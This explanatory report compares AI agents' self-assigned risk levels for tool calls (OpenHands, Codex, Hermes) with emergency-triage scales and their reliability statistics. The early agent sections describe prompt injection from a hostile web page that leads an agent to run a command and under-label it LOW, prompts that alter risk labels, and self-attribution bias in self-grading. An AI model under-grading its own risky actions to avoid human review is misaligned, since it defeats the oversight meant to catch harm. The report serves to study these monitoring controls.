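# How reliably can AI agents grade the severity of their own actions?

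## What is severity grading, and how is its reliability measured?

Severity grading means sorting cases into a few ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, according to how much harm a case could cause or how quickly it needs attention. Emergency departments grade patients this way on arrival, and some AI agents now grade their actions this way before carrying them out. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can change files, run programs or reach other people. In both settings, the level affects what happens next. An agent system usually has one fixed response for each level, which is to run the action, ask a person, or block it. The grader is the person, model or set of rules that assigns the level. Because the response is automatic, a grader's mistake leads the system to respond wrongly unless something later catches it.

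### From an action to a fixed response

An agent acts by calling a tool. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in OpenHands, an open-source framework for agents that write software. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Each request is one action, such as a shell command that lists a directory, an edit to a configuration file or a message to a customer. Grading happens after the request and before the tool runs, while the software can still stop the action.

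Wang and colleagues separate grading from enforcement. A component called the security analyzer rates each tool call as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN risk. A second component, the confirmation policy, uses that rating to determine whether a person must approve the call. Developers can replace either component without changing the other.

OpenHands' default analyzer uses the severity grade that the model gives its own action. According to *Security*, a page of the project's documentation, the software adds a `security_risk` field to every tool that can do more than read, and the model fills it in while writing the command. The page's sample call, `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, deletes a temporary directory and is labelled HIGH. The analyzer reads the label and passes it on, which adds no waiting time because it needs no second call to a model.

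OpenHands' own documents are not quite consistent about whether the agent rates its own actions. One passage of *Security & Action Confirmation*, a guide for developers, says that the analyzer uses a separate model "to avoid conflicts with the main agent". OpenHands' reference pages for the same component say that the analyzer looks up the label the agent wrote. In *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) also found that the agent rates itself, which seems to be the right reading.

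OpenHands defines the levels mostly by what kind of thing an action does. LOW covers reading and searching. MEDIUM covers actions that change a user's data, such as editing or creating a file, and also calls to outside services. HIGH covers deletion, system commands and attempts to gain wider privileges. The default confirmation policy compares the level with a threshold and asks a person about anything at or above it:

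| Level | Threshold HIGH (default) | Threshold MEDIUM | Threshold LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | runs | runs | asks a person |
| MEDIUM | runs | asks a person | asks a person |
| HIGH | asks a person | asks a person | asks a person |
| UNKNOWN | asks a person, unless the developer turns this off | same | same |

UNKNOWN means that an action has no severity grade. According to the OpenHands reference pages, trying to rank it against the other three labels produces an error. An action that arrives without a label counts as UNKNOWN. Under the default settings, a model that omits the label therefore causes an interruption, but wrongly labeling an action LOW would go unnoticed.

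The table has four labels but only two responses, so with the default threshold, only the boundary between MEDIUM and HIGH has practical consequences. If the model grades a file edit LOW when it should have graded it MEDIUM, the edit runs either way. If it grades a deletion MEDIUM when it should have graded it HIGH, the deletion runs without the model asking anyone first. That second error is under-grading, which means giving a level lower than the case deserves. The opposite, over-grading, leads to an unnecessary question. This kind of policy never blocks an action by itself. If the person says no, the agent receives the refusal, with a reason if the person gives one, and may try something safer.

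### Three ways to assign the level

In this arrangement, the agent labels its own action. This takes little extra computation, and the model has the full context of the task when it writes the label. But whatever misled the model about the action can also mislead it about the label. If a hostile web page has manipulated an agent into running a command, the same page can manipulate it into labeling the command LOW. The developers of OpenHands acknowledge that the model is open to manipulation, and one of their own examples shows how easily a prompt can change the label. The user asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this as a high-risk action so that the confirmation prompt will appear. A model may also judge an action more leniently because it took the action itself, a tendency known as self-attribution bias.

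In the second arrangement, a separate model call, the reviewer, grades the proposed action before it runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work this way. Its main agent runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent can replace the person who would otherwise approve requests to cross that limit. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code that this reviewer receives a shortened reconstruction of the conversation and the exact planned action, and must answer in a strict format. If it times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex treats that as a refusal. The reviewer receives only the requests that the sandbox and the written rules haven't already settled.

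Some reviewers don't assign a severity level themselves. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, has an optional gate in which a second model picks the response directly, answering with one word for approve, deny or escalate. Other reviewers return a numerical score. OpenHands can send the recent conversation and the pending action to an outside service run by the security company Gray Swan, and OpenHands then converts the service's score into LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.

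In the third arrangement, people set the level for each type of action in advance. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, gives each tool a setting of always, ask or never, and uses patterns to refine that setting for particular files and commands. Codex applies rules based on a command's opening words, so `git status` can run without a prompt while other commands prompt the user. Barbaste and colleagues also describe twelve patterns in Hermes, covering actions such as wiping a disk, that stay in force even when the user has turned off every other approval.

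A fixed rule always gives the same text the same level, whereas a model's sampled output may vary. But a fixed rule cannot weigh circumstances. If it grades all deletions HIGH, it treats a temporary cache and a customer database alike. Rules also miss cases their writers did not foresee. The known gaps that OpenHands lists for its pattern matcher include commands disguised with Cyrillic letters that look Latin and any text beyond the first 30,000 characters.

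Real products combine these arrangements. According to Barbaste and colleagues, both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code apply written rules first, then a model, with a person or the operating system as the final safeguard. OpenHands can run several graders on the same action and keep the highest level any of them returns. Its developers chose this over averaging because the graders all read the same input and so are not independent. By default, if one grader returns UNKNOWN and another returns LOW, the combined level is LOW. A developer who wants an UNKNOWN to trigger a question has to change a setting.

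### Why compare agents with emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when more of them need attention than staff can see at once. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is most urgent. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023) ties each of the scale's five categories to a maximum waiting time. Category 1 patients should be seen immediately, and those in categories 2 to 5 within 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes respectively. The policy also sets the share of patients a department should see within these limits, from 100% in category 1 down to 70% in categories 4 and 5.

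Triage is structured much like an agent's risk levels. Each has a few ordered categories, with a response attached to each category, and is used to ration a scarce resource. In a hospital that resource is clinicians' time, and for an agent it is the attention of the person who answers its questions. Over-grading therefore always uses up some of that resource. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, studied nurses in Venice who grade emergency calls by telephone, and note that systematic over-triage can tie up vehicles that a later, more urgent caller will need. As with an agent's risk levels, there are more grades than responses. Italian dispatchers use four colour codes, but white and green both mean an ordinary vehicle, and yellow and red both mean one that travels urgently with emergency devices. In practice,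 the nurse's main decision is whether the call deserves at least yellow.

Triage is a useful comparison mainly because researchers have measured its errors for decades. But it differs from an AI agent grading its own actions in several ways, some of which suggest the agent would be more reliable and others less.

A nurse who grades a patient's chest pain has no stake in finding it mild, but an agent that grades the severity of its own command may be biased toward a low grade, because it has just decided that the command was a good idea.

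Refusing an action also usually does less harm than refusing a patient, because the agent can propose something else a few seconds later and an emergency department can't. An agent system can therefore tolerate more over-grading per case, at least until the person at the keyboard starts approving actions without reading them. Some refusals do cause harm, for instance when the action would have stopped a runaway process. Under-grading is harder to correct in an agent system, because the action has usually finished running before anyone can look at it again. Emergency staff get a second chance at an under-graded patient, since the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine requires departments to re-assess patients who are still waiting and to triage them again if their condition changes.

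The last difference is that nurses share protocols and training but have separate experience, whereas copies of one model share nearly everything and so may make more of the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared which questions models got wrong on a forecasting task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for runs of different models. A standard formula converts a correlation r among N graders into an equivalent number of independent graders, N / (1 + (N − 1) × r). By this formula, ten copies of one model count for about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models for about 2.2. The exact figures may not carry over from forecasting to risk grading, but copies of one model probably still share more mistakes than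 different models do. The overlap between different models may also grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that their mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Agreement, repeatability and accuracy

"Reliable" can mean several things, and studies of triage distinguish between them. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* separates how consistently several nurses give the same patient the same level (called agreement here), how consistently one nurse gives the same case the same level at different times (repeatability), and whether the level reflects the patient's true urgency (accuracy). Measuring accuracy requires a reference level, which researchers treat as correct because experts set it, because rules dictate it, or because of what later happened to the patient. Agreement and repeatability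 are easier to measure because they don't require a reference level, which is why the literature contains so many measurements of them.

To test repeatability in people, researchers have to wait before asking them to grade the same cases again. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, ten respondents from each of two groups graded ten written cases a second time after one week. A model retains nothing between separate calls, so researchers can send it the same input again right away. The answers may still differ, because models normally pick each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and Hermes sets it to zero for its approval gate so that the model always picks the most likely word. This makes the model's answers more repeatable but not more accurate, because a model that misjudges a command at temperature zero will tend to misjudge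 it the same way each time.

Comparing grades from two copies of one model comes closer to testing repeatability than agreement, because it amounts to asking the same grader twice. The usual agreement statistics assume separate graders. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* lists independence of the raters among the assumptions behind kappa, the most common measure of agreement.

Two graders who are both highly accurate must also agree with each other most of the time. If each matches the reference level on 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80%, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since two graders can give the same wrong grade on every case. It only sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If a pair agrees on 86% of cases, at least one grader is wrong on each of the other 14%, so their average accuracy cannot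 exceed 93%.

### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Suppose two graders each rate the same 200 actions by a coding agent. In this invented example, most of the actions are harmless, as one would expect in ordinary work.

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: low** | 150 | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| **A: medium** | 10 | 15 | 3 | 28 |
| **A: high** | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **Total** | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 |

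The graders give the same level to 150 + 15 + 7 = 172 actions, a raw agreement of 86%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because each grader calls 80% of actions low. Two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions as the graders would both choose low for 64% of actions (0.80 × 0.80), medium for 2.1% and high for 0.3%, giving a chance agreement of 66.4%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to correct for this. His coefficient, kappa, takes the observed agreement P and the agreement E that chance would produce:

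κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Here κ = (0.86 − 0.664) / (1 − 0.664) = 0.58.

Whether 0.58 is good depends on which scale one uses. On the scale used in *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, 0.40 to 0.59 is weak. Vicovaro and colleagues cite a third convention, under which values below 0.60 are unacceptably low for health care. These bands are rules of thumb, so it seems better to look at the number itself, and better still to look at the table of ratings it was calculated from.

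Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all cases fall in one level. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters scored 20 observations on each item of a checklist. On one item, they agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.027. Almost every rating was the same, so the agreement expected by chance was almost as high. The same problem can arise when few of an agent's actions are dangerous, and a single action can then change kappa greatly. If two graders each rate exactly 2 of 200 actions high, and pick different ones, they agree on 98% of actions and kappa is −0.01. If they have one of those high ratings in common, kappa is 0.49.

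Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements alike, whether one grader said low and the other medium, or one said low and the other high. Weighted kappa counts the second kind as worse. It assigns each cell of the table a penalty w that grows with the distance between the two levels, and compares the penalties observed with those expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed count) / (sum of w × expected count)

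Linear weights set the penalty equal to the number of levels between the grades; quadratic weights square it, so that a two-level gap costs four times as much as a one-level gap. In the example all 28 disagreements are one level apart, so the observed penalty is 28 under either scheme. The expected penalty is 84.8 with linear weights and 120 with quadratic ones. Weighted kappa comes out at 0.67 and 0.77. (Many triage studies give an intraclass correlation coefficient instead, which under certain conditions equals the quadratic version.)

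Weighting raises the coefficient from 0.58 to 0.77 for the same grades because the two graders never confused low with high. Chance would produce 120 penalty points, about 70 of them from pairs in which one grader says low and the other says high. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, makes a similar objection to weighted kappa in triage research, arguing that it plays down disagreements of one category and so makes scales look more reliable than they are. *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* shows a gap in real data, with a weighted kappa of 0.596 and an unweighted kappa of 0.48 for one set of Canadian triage records.

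The objection is especially strong for agents, because a one-level disagreement may be the only kind that matters. By default, OpenHands asks a person about an action only if it is graded HIGH. Grader A would send 12 actions to that person and grader B would send 10. At least one grader rated 15 actions high, but both did so for only 7 of them. Of the other 8, 5 would run without a question under B's grades and 3 under A's. Reporting only the 86%, or only the 0.77, would hide this disagreement. Merging low and medium into one category does not reveal it either, since raw agreement rises to 96% and kappa is 0.62.

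Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles situations that kappa does not. It works with any number of graders and tolerates gaps where a grader skipped a case. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_obs / D_exp

D_obs is the average squared distance between two grades given to the same case. D_exp is the average squared distance between two grades drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of case or grader. The researcher must define distance. If any two different levels are equally far apart, alpha in the example is 0.58, almost the same as kappa. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and distance is the difference between the numbers, alpha is 0.77, like quadratic kappa.

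Alpha can also use a distance meant for ordered categories, which places two levels further apart the more grades lie between them. This distance is the total number of grades in the two levels and any level between them, minus half the grades in the two levels themselves. Of the 400 grades in the example, 320 are low, 58 medium and 22 high, so low and medium are 189 units apart, while medium and high are only 40 apart. Because the distances are squared, a confusion between medium and high counts about one twenty-second as much as one between low and medium. With this distance, alpha is 0.72. The distance is sensible for many purposes, but in a system that asks a person only about high-risk actions, it gives little weight to confusions between medium and high, which change whether the person is asked.

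### Levels as boundaries on a continuous range

Severity varies along a range, and each severity level covers the part of that range between two boundaries. Deleting a scratch file is less severe than deleting a folder of drafts, which is less severe than deleting a production database, and many actions fall between them. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instructs a reviewer model to give both a level and a score from 0 to 1: low is 0 to 0.3, medium is 0.3 to 0.6, high is 0.6 to 0.85, and critical is 0.85 to 1. The levels are unequal in width, and a score of exactly 0.3 fits two of them as written. The Gray Swan reviewer in OpenHands also separates levels with cut-off points, which are adjustable. When a model writes only MEDIUM, the level still has boundaries, but readers can't tell where they are.

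The wording of a policy can change a severity grade even when nobody's opinion of the danger has changed. In OpenHands' standard definitions, a call to an outside service is MEDIUM, but in a sample policy it offers developers as a model for their own, network access is HIGH. A request to fetch data from a web address would run at once under the first and wait for a person under the second.

Two graders who rank every case in the same order can therefore still disagree. If A and B ordered all 200 actions identically, but A called the top 12 high and B called only the top 10 high, they would differ on two actions, and A would give both the higher grade. In any table of paired grades, if the graders differ only in where they set a boundary, the same grader will be higher in every disagreement at that boundary. In the invented example, A is higher on five of the medium-or-high disagreements and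 B on three, and the low-or-medium ones split ten and ten. So different boundaries cannot explain all the disagreements. The graders must also judge some of the actions differently, or grade inconsistently from one action to the next.

Vicovaro and colleagues tried to measure the two sources of disagreement separately in their telephone-triage nurses, using a model that Nucci and colleagues published in 2021. In this model, each nurse privately judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a call belongs in the category "at least yellow", and assigns a yellow or red code if that judgment is above the nurse's personal boundary. Differences between nurses' boundaries can raise or lower measured agreement. If two nurses both place a call at 0.6, but one has a boundary of 0.3 and the other of 0.7, they assign different codes although they see the call alike. If they instead place a call at 0.3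 and 0.7, with boundaries of 0.2 and 0.6 respectively, both choose at least yellow although they see the call differently.

For the experiment, two experienced nurses who were the centre's authorities on the protocol listened to 25 recorded emergency calls and rated each from 0 to 10. The researchers kept 15 calls whose ratings covered nearly the whole range. Then 21 other nurses each listened to the 15 recordings and chose a colour code for each. To estimate a nurse's boundary, the researchers started with the experts' ratings as a guess at what the nurse thought of each call, then adjusted both the guesses and the boundary until they fitted the nurse's answers.

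The average boundary was 0.53, close to the neutral value of 0.5, so the group had little overall bias toward or against sending an urgent vehicle, but individual nurses varied. Three had boundaries slightly above 0.70, which means they needed strong evidence before sending an urgent vehicle, and one had a boundary slightly below 0.30. Nurses with higher boundaries also tended to have assigned a larger share of white and green codes in their real work during 2019, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

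Correcting for the boundary greatly changed some nurses' agreement with the experts. One nurse's kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.73, and another's from 0.59 to 0.87. These two apparently judged the calls much as the experts did but drew the line elsewhere. Five others had boundaries near 0.5 and the lowest agreement with the experts, so their difficulty was in judging the calls. Vicovaro and colleagues conclude that the two groups need different training. Even after the correction, the average kappa between pairs of nurses was only 0.47, which suggests that most of the disagreement among the nurses came from how they judged the patients.

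The corrected figures probably overstate the nurses' agreement with the experts. The method starts from the experts' ratings, and fifteen yes-or-no answers per nurse provide little evidence for moving away from them, so part of that agreement comes from the starting point. The comparison with the 2019 records avoids this problem because those codes came from live calls, so it is better evidence that personal boundaries are real and fairly stable. The sample was small and came from one centre, and the researchers do not claim that it represents Italian telephone triage.

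Agreement also depended on how close a call was to the boundary. After the correction, all 21 nurses agreed with the experts on four calls, which the experts had rated 1, 9, 10 and 10. On two calls that the experts rated 5, just under the boundary, 71% and 29% of the nurses agreed with them. Distance from the boundary did not explain every disagreement. A third of the nurses under-graded a call that the experts rated 8, from an 82-year-old woman with a history of heart disease and an irregular heartbeat, perhaps because she made the call herself in a clear, loud voice. The same graders will usually agree more on a test full of obvious cases than on one full of borderline cases, so kappas from studies with different mixes of cases are hard to compare.

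## How consistently do trained people assign triage levels?

To limit disagreement, triage scales break the grading into steps and give nurses written criteria for each one. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of US emergency departments use, has four steps. Some steps are close to fixed rules, while others leave most of the decision to the nurse.

### The four steps of the Emergency Severity Index

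The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions that nurses must answer in order. For the sickest patients, nurses need to answer only the first one or two.

| Step | Question | Result | What the rules fix | What the nurse judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment? | Yes: level 1 | Which treatments count | Whether the patient needs one now |
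| B | Is this a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress? | Yes: level 2 | A few cases, such as a fall of 20 feet or more | Nearly everything else |
| C | How many kinds of resource will the patient need? | None: level 5; one: level 4; two or more: level 3 | What counts as a resource | What the doctor is likely to order |
| D | Are the vital signs in the high-risk range? | Yes: reconsider the level | The limits for each age group | Whether to raise the level |

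Step A depends on a list of treatments that includes assisted breathing, defibrillation, blood transfusion and certain emergency drugs. A brain scan for a suspected stroke does not count because it is a test, not a treatment.

Step B relies most on judgement. A nurse should consider level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, but shouldn't assign it automatically. Someone with an injured limb and a pain score of 10 can have ice and painkillers and wait, as long as the nerves and blood vessels are intact, but someone in severe pain from a kidney stone should get level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses were accurate only about 43% of the time at this step. Its 2023 edition also dropped two questions from step B, because nurses in crowded departments tended to grade patients by how many beds were free, while the level is meant to describe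 the patient's condition.

Step C has exact counting rules. The nurse counts kinds of resource, so three blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Drugs given into a vein count, but tablets do not. Predicting what the patient will need is the uncertain part. A patient with a cut hand who needs only stitches uses one resource and gets level 4. If the nurse also expects an X-ray, the same patient gets level 3.

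Step D uses what earlier editions called danger-zone vital signs. For an adult, these are a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If a patient has any of these signs, the nurse must reconsider the level, but it does not rise automatically.

### Pooled agreement on the main scales

Meta-analyses combine the results of many agreement studies into one average. Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability of the emergency severity index*, pooled 19 studies from six countries and got a coefficient of 0.791. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017) gives 0.751 from seven studies of that system, a British scale that uses flowcharts for different complaints. Agreement is much lower on the Australasian scale, for which Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi (2017), in *The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised*, quote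 a pooled value of 0.39. These averages are rough guides because they seem to mix weighted with unweighted kappas, and written cases with real patients.

Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, did separate the two kinds of kappa. They pooled 13 studies of how nurses, doctors and triage experts graded children, and reported a weighted kappa for each scale:

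| Scale | Weighted kappa for children (95% interval) | Studies available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 0.810 (0.711–0.877) | Five, three of which used unweighted kappa |
| Manchester | 0.755 (0.522–0.883) | One Dutch study with two groups |
| Canadian | 0.571 (0.372–0.720) | Three, all Canadian |
| Australasian | 0.25 (0.202–0.297) | Three, all Australian |

Across all four scales, weighted kappa averaged 0.740 for written cases and 0.709 for real patients, a small difference given the uncertainty in both. But results varied greatly between studies, and sampling error accounted for only about 1% of that variation, so the averages depend heavily on which studies have been done. Two later studies raised unweighted kappa for the Emergency Severity Index from 0.672 to 0.787.

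Some of the disagreement on the Australasian scale may come from its wording. Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi point out that levels 4 and 5 share the same physical criteria, so a patient who is fully conscious, with normal breathing and stable circulation, could be placed in either. An older Australian test fits this explanation, though it used only ten written cases, too few to settle the matter. According to the systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, 31 nurses graded the cases, and agreement was 79% at level 3 but only 38.7% at level 5.

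Weighting can change kappa even more when a scale has five levels. Suppose two nurses use all five levels equally often and differ by exactly one level on 40% of patients. They agree on 60%, and would agree on 20% by chance, so ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. Quadratic weights penalize each disagreement by the square of the difference in levels. The average penalty is 0.4 per patient, compared with 4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. In *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, ten Canadian nurses graded 200 emergency cases after training in one of two scales. Quadratic kappa was 0.91 for the Canadian scale and 0.89 for the Emergency Severity Index. The nurses could have reached those figures while choosing different levels for a large minority of patients.

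Results for the Canadian scale alone span almost the whole range:

| What the nurses graded | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 693 patients | Unweighted kappa | 0.20 |
| 569 patients, with an electronic version of the scale | Unweighted kappa | 0.40 |
| 2,838 real visits, regraded from the charts | Kappa | 0.60 |
| 42 written cases, also graded by doctors and ambulance staff | Weighted kappa | 0.77 |
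| 200 emergency cases | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.91 |

The first, second and fourth rows come from *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, and the third from *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*. The two lowest results are both unweighted and come from real patients, so it is hard to tell how much each factor lowers the figure.

Written cases leave out one source of disagreement, since two nurses may learn different things from the same patient. In *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage*, two experienced nurses, one after the other, interviewed each of 201 patients. Before they knew the patient's vital signs, they chose the same level out of five for 53% of patients, with a kappa of 0.30. The levels ranged from calling an ambulance to staying at home, so the study did not test any of the four scales above, but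 it shows how much nurses can differ when each takes the patient's history separately.

### Nurses who agree on the wrong level

Meta-analyses of agreement cannot show whether nurses choose the right level. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, measured both agreement and accuracy in four Swiss hospitals. Sixty-nine nurses graded 30 cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, translated into German, and the handbook's answers served as the reference levels. The nurses could consult a printed copy of the steps but not each other.

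The nurses agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but they matched the reference level on only 59.6% of gradings. They graded 26.8% too low and 13.6% too high. Accuracy was worst for the most urgent patients:

| Reference level | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 42.8% | 57.2% | – |
| 2 | 47.8% | 50.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 12.6% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
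| 5 (least urgent) | 63.2% | – | 36.8% |

Alpha could be high despite these errors partly because it treats one-level differences as minor. The test also had five to seven cases at each level, and this wide spread made it easier for nurses to rank the patients alike. The nurses also shared some mistakes. Only one of the 69 gave the reference level to a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever. Jordi and colleagues suggest that similar training may have led nurses in different hospitals to make the same errors.

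Problems with the reference levels may also have lowered accuracy. Two experts reviewed the cases that nurses often got wrong and thought that two of the level 1 cases, including the lung patient, didn't make clear whether the patient needed immediate treatment. Leaving both out would raise accuracy at level 1 from 43% to about 59%, but overall accuracy only from 60% to about 63%. Local practice caused at least one other difficulty, because one hospital required a blood test before any psychiatric referral, which can change the number of resources a nurse expects at step C.

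Accuracy at level 1 ranged from 14% to 54% between hospitals. The two large hospitals did best. They gave regular refresher training, but they probably also saw more level 1 patients. Experience made little difference. Nurses with up to five years in emergency care got 60.5% right, and those with more got 59.3%. Even so, 78% of the nurses felt confident or very confident about their test answers, and 86% about their everyday triage decisions.

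A later international test gave almost the same accuracy. Eighty-seven nurses trained in the Emergency Severity Index, working in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, matched the reference level on 59.2% of standard written cases, with an alpha of 0.73. Accuracy did not differ between countries or with experience. As in Switzerland, the nurses were most accurate on medium-urgency cases (76%, compared with 44% for high and 54% for low). This may be because nurses see medium-urgency patients most often, but choosing the middle level when unsure would produce the same pattern. Accuracy was also lower for children (47%) than for adults (66%).

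The two results are probably less independent than they look, because both teams took their cases from the scale's official teaching material. Any badly written cases could have lowered both scores. The Emergency Nurses Association accepts 59% as the accuracy that studies have found, and says nurses need better education in using the scale. Jordi and colleagues cite expert checks of triage in working departments that found accuracy between 77% and 94%.

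### Swedish ambulance nurses

Triage may be harder before a patient reaches hospital. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026) tested nurses in one Swedish region's ambulance service, which uses a local version of the South African Triage Scale (SATS). Its four levels, from most to least urgent, are red, orange, yellow and green.

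The nurse first scores the patient's vital signs, adding points for injury and difficulty moving, and the total determines a colour. The nurse then checks a list of symptoms and signs called discriminators, any of which can raise the colour. Finally, a nurse who thinks the patient is sicker than the colour suggests can raise it again.

In autumn 2025, 34 of the region's 223 eligible nurses graded 30 written cases online, which took about 70 minutes. They could look things up but not consult colleagues. The researchers told them there were no predefined correct answers, to encourage them to use their own judgement. The researchers discarded ten unusable answers, which left 1,010 gradings.

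Alpha for the four colours was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.71. All 34 nurses chose the same colour for three cases. Their answers covered all four colours for nine cases and three colours for another 13. The nurses agreed most when the patient had clearly abnormal vital signs or an obviously serious condition, and least when symptoms were vague and vital signs nearly normal.

Because the nurses recorded each step, the study also shows where they diverged. For one case, 33 of the 34 scores came out green. Nine nurses then selected a discriminator that raised the patient to red, while 25 selected none. Of those 25, 13 raised the level by hand: five to yellow, six to orange and two to red. The final grades were 12 green, five yellow, six orange and 11 red, so half of the nurses considered the patient urgent (orange or red). For another case, every nurse's score was green, but 16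 added a discriminator that raised the patient to orange and 18 added nothing.

Nurses raised levels by hand in 25 of the 30 cases, and in 199 of the 1,010 gradings. About two-thirds of these changes started from green. In one case, 25 of the 34 nurses overrode the result, which suggests that the written criteria had missed something most of them considered important. Deshayes and colleagues consider this flexibility a key contributor to the low agreement. Yet alpha rose only from 0.60 to 0.62 when they left out the manual changes. Much of the disagreement must therefore have arisen when the nurses chose discriminators, even though choosing from a written list looks more like following rules than changing a level by hand does.

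The researchers also merged red with orange as urgent, and yellow with green as non-urgent. Alpha then fell from 0.60 to 0.47, because the two calculations count disagreement differently. The four-colour figure used an ordinal scale, on which yellow against orange is a smaller disagreement than green against red. The two-category figure used a nominal scale, which treats both as complete disagreements. Merging also changes how much disagreement is expected by chance. The drop therefore doesn't show that nurses agreed less about urgency than about colours. Two nurses who choose the same colour are always in the same merged category, so merging can't reduce the share of matching grades.

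The 0.47 is still poor in itself. It means pairs of nurses disagreed about urgency 53% as often as randomly paired grades would. With two categories, random pairs differ at most about half the time, so two nurses would have disagreed on no more than about 27% of cases on average.

Neither years in the ambulance service nor specialist training was associated with the level assigned. The odds of choosing red or orange changed by a factor of 1.01 for each extra year of service (95% interval 0.98 to 1.05). The estimates for specialists are much less certain because only one participant was an emergency specialist and two were anaesthesia specialists. The analysis tested whether experienced nurses chose higher or lower levels, not whether they agreed more with each other. The Swiss and international studies are better evidence that experience alone does little to improve accuracy.

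Lasting differences in how cautious nurses were explain little of the disagreement. A nurse who graded one patient higher than her colleagues did would not reliably do so with the next. In the study's statistical model, lasting differences between nurses accounted for only about 7% of the variation within a case, with a variance of 0.25 compared with a fixed 3.3 for the unexplained variation between individual gradings. The personal boundaries that Vicovaro and colleagues found in Venice seem to have mattered less here.

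Only 15% of eligible nurses took part, and tiredness may have made the answers less consistent. Telling nurses that there was no right answer may also have encouraged them to differ. But every nurse had the same complete information and no patient getting worse in front of them, which should have made agreement easier than in an ambulance.

### Why reviewers judge the evidence differently

Part of the difference is only in the labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues call 0.571 "moderate", while Deshayes and colleagues call 0.60 "poor" because they follow Krippendorff's advice to treat anything below 0.67 as too low to rely on. That standard is stricter than the usual bands for kappa.

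The favourable verdict rests on pooled averages. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that agreement in children's triage is substantial and should count as acceptable, but they also warn that weighted kappa overestimates agreement and that a one-level error may endanger a critically ill patient. Mirhaghi, who worked on several of these meta-analyses, adds that very sick and non-urgent patients are rare, so the large disagreements that weighted kappa penalises most have few chances to occur. A pooled coefficient can also reveal little about accuracy. The Manchester meta-analysis describes its coefficient of 0.751 as substantial, yet reports that more than half of patients got the wrong level.

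*Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* covered research on adults up to March 2009 and included only studies that reported agreement separately for each triage level. The reviewers rated nine of the ten included studies as low quality and one as medium, mainly because the patients and nurses were unrepresentative or poorly described. The kappas ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Because of the studies' quality, the reviewers found the evidence insufficient for every five-level scale they assessed, and limited for one four-level scale with a kappa of 0.45.

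"Insufficient" here means that the studies were too weak to support a conclusion, not that they showed nurses disagreeing. None of the ten studies tested the Emergency Severity Index, so the review provides little evidence about the scale with the best pooled figures. Its criticism of the methods still applies to much of the newer work, because the Swiss, international and Swedish studies also used written cases. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) still lists reliability among that scale's unresolved problems.

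## How often is triage wrong, and which patients are graded too low?

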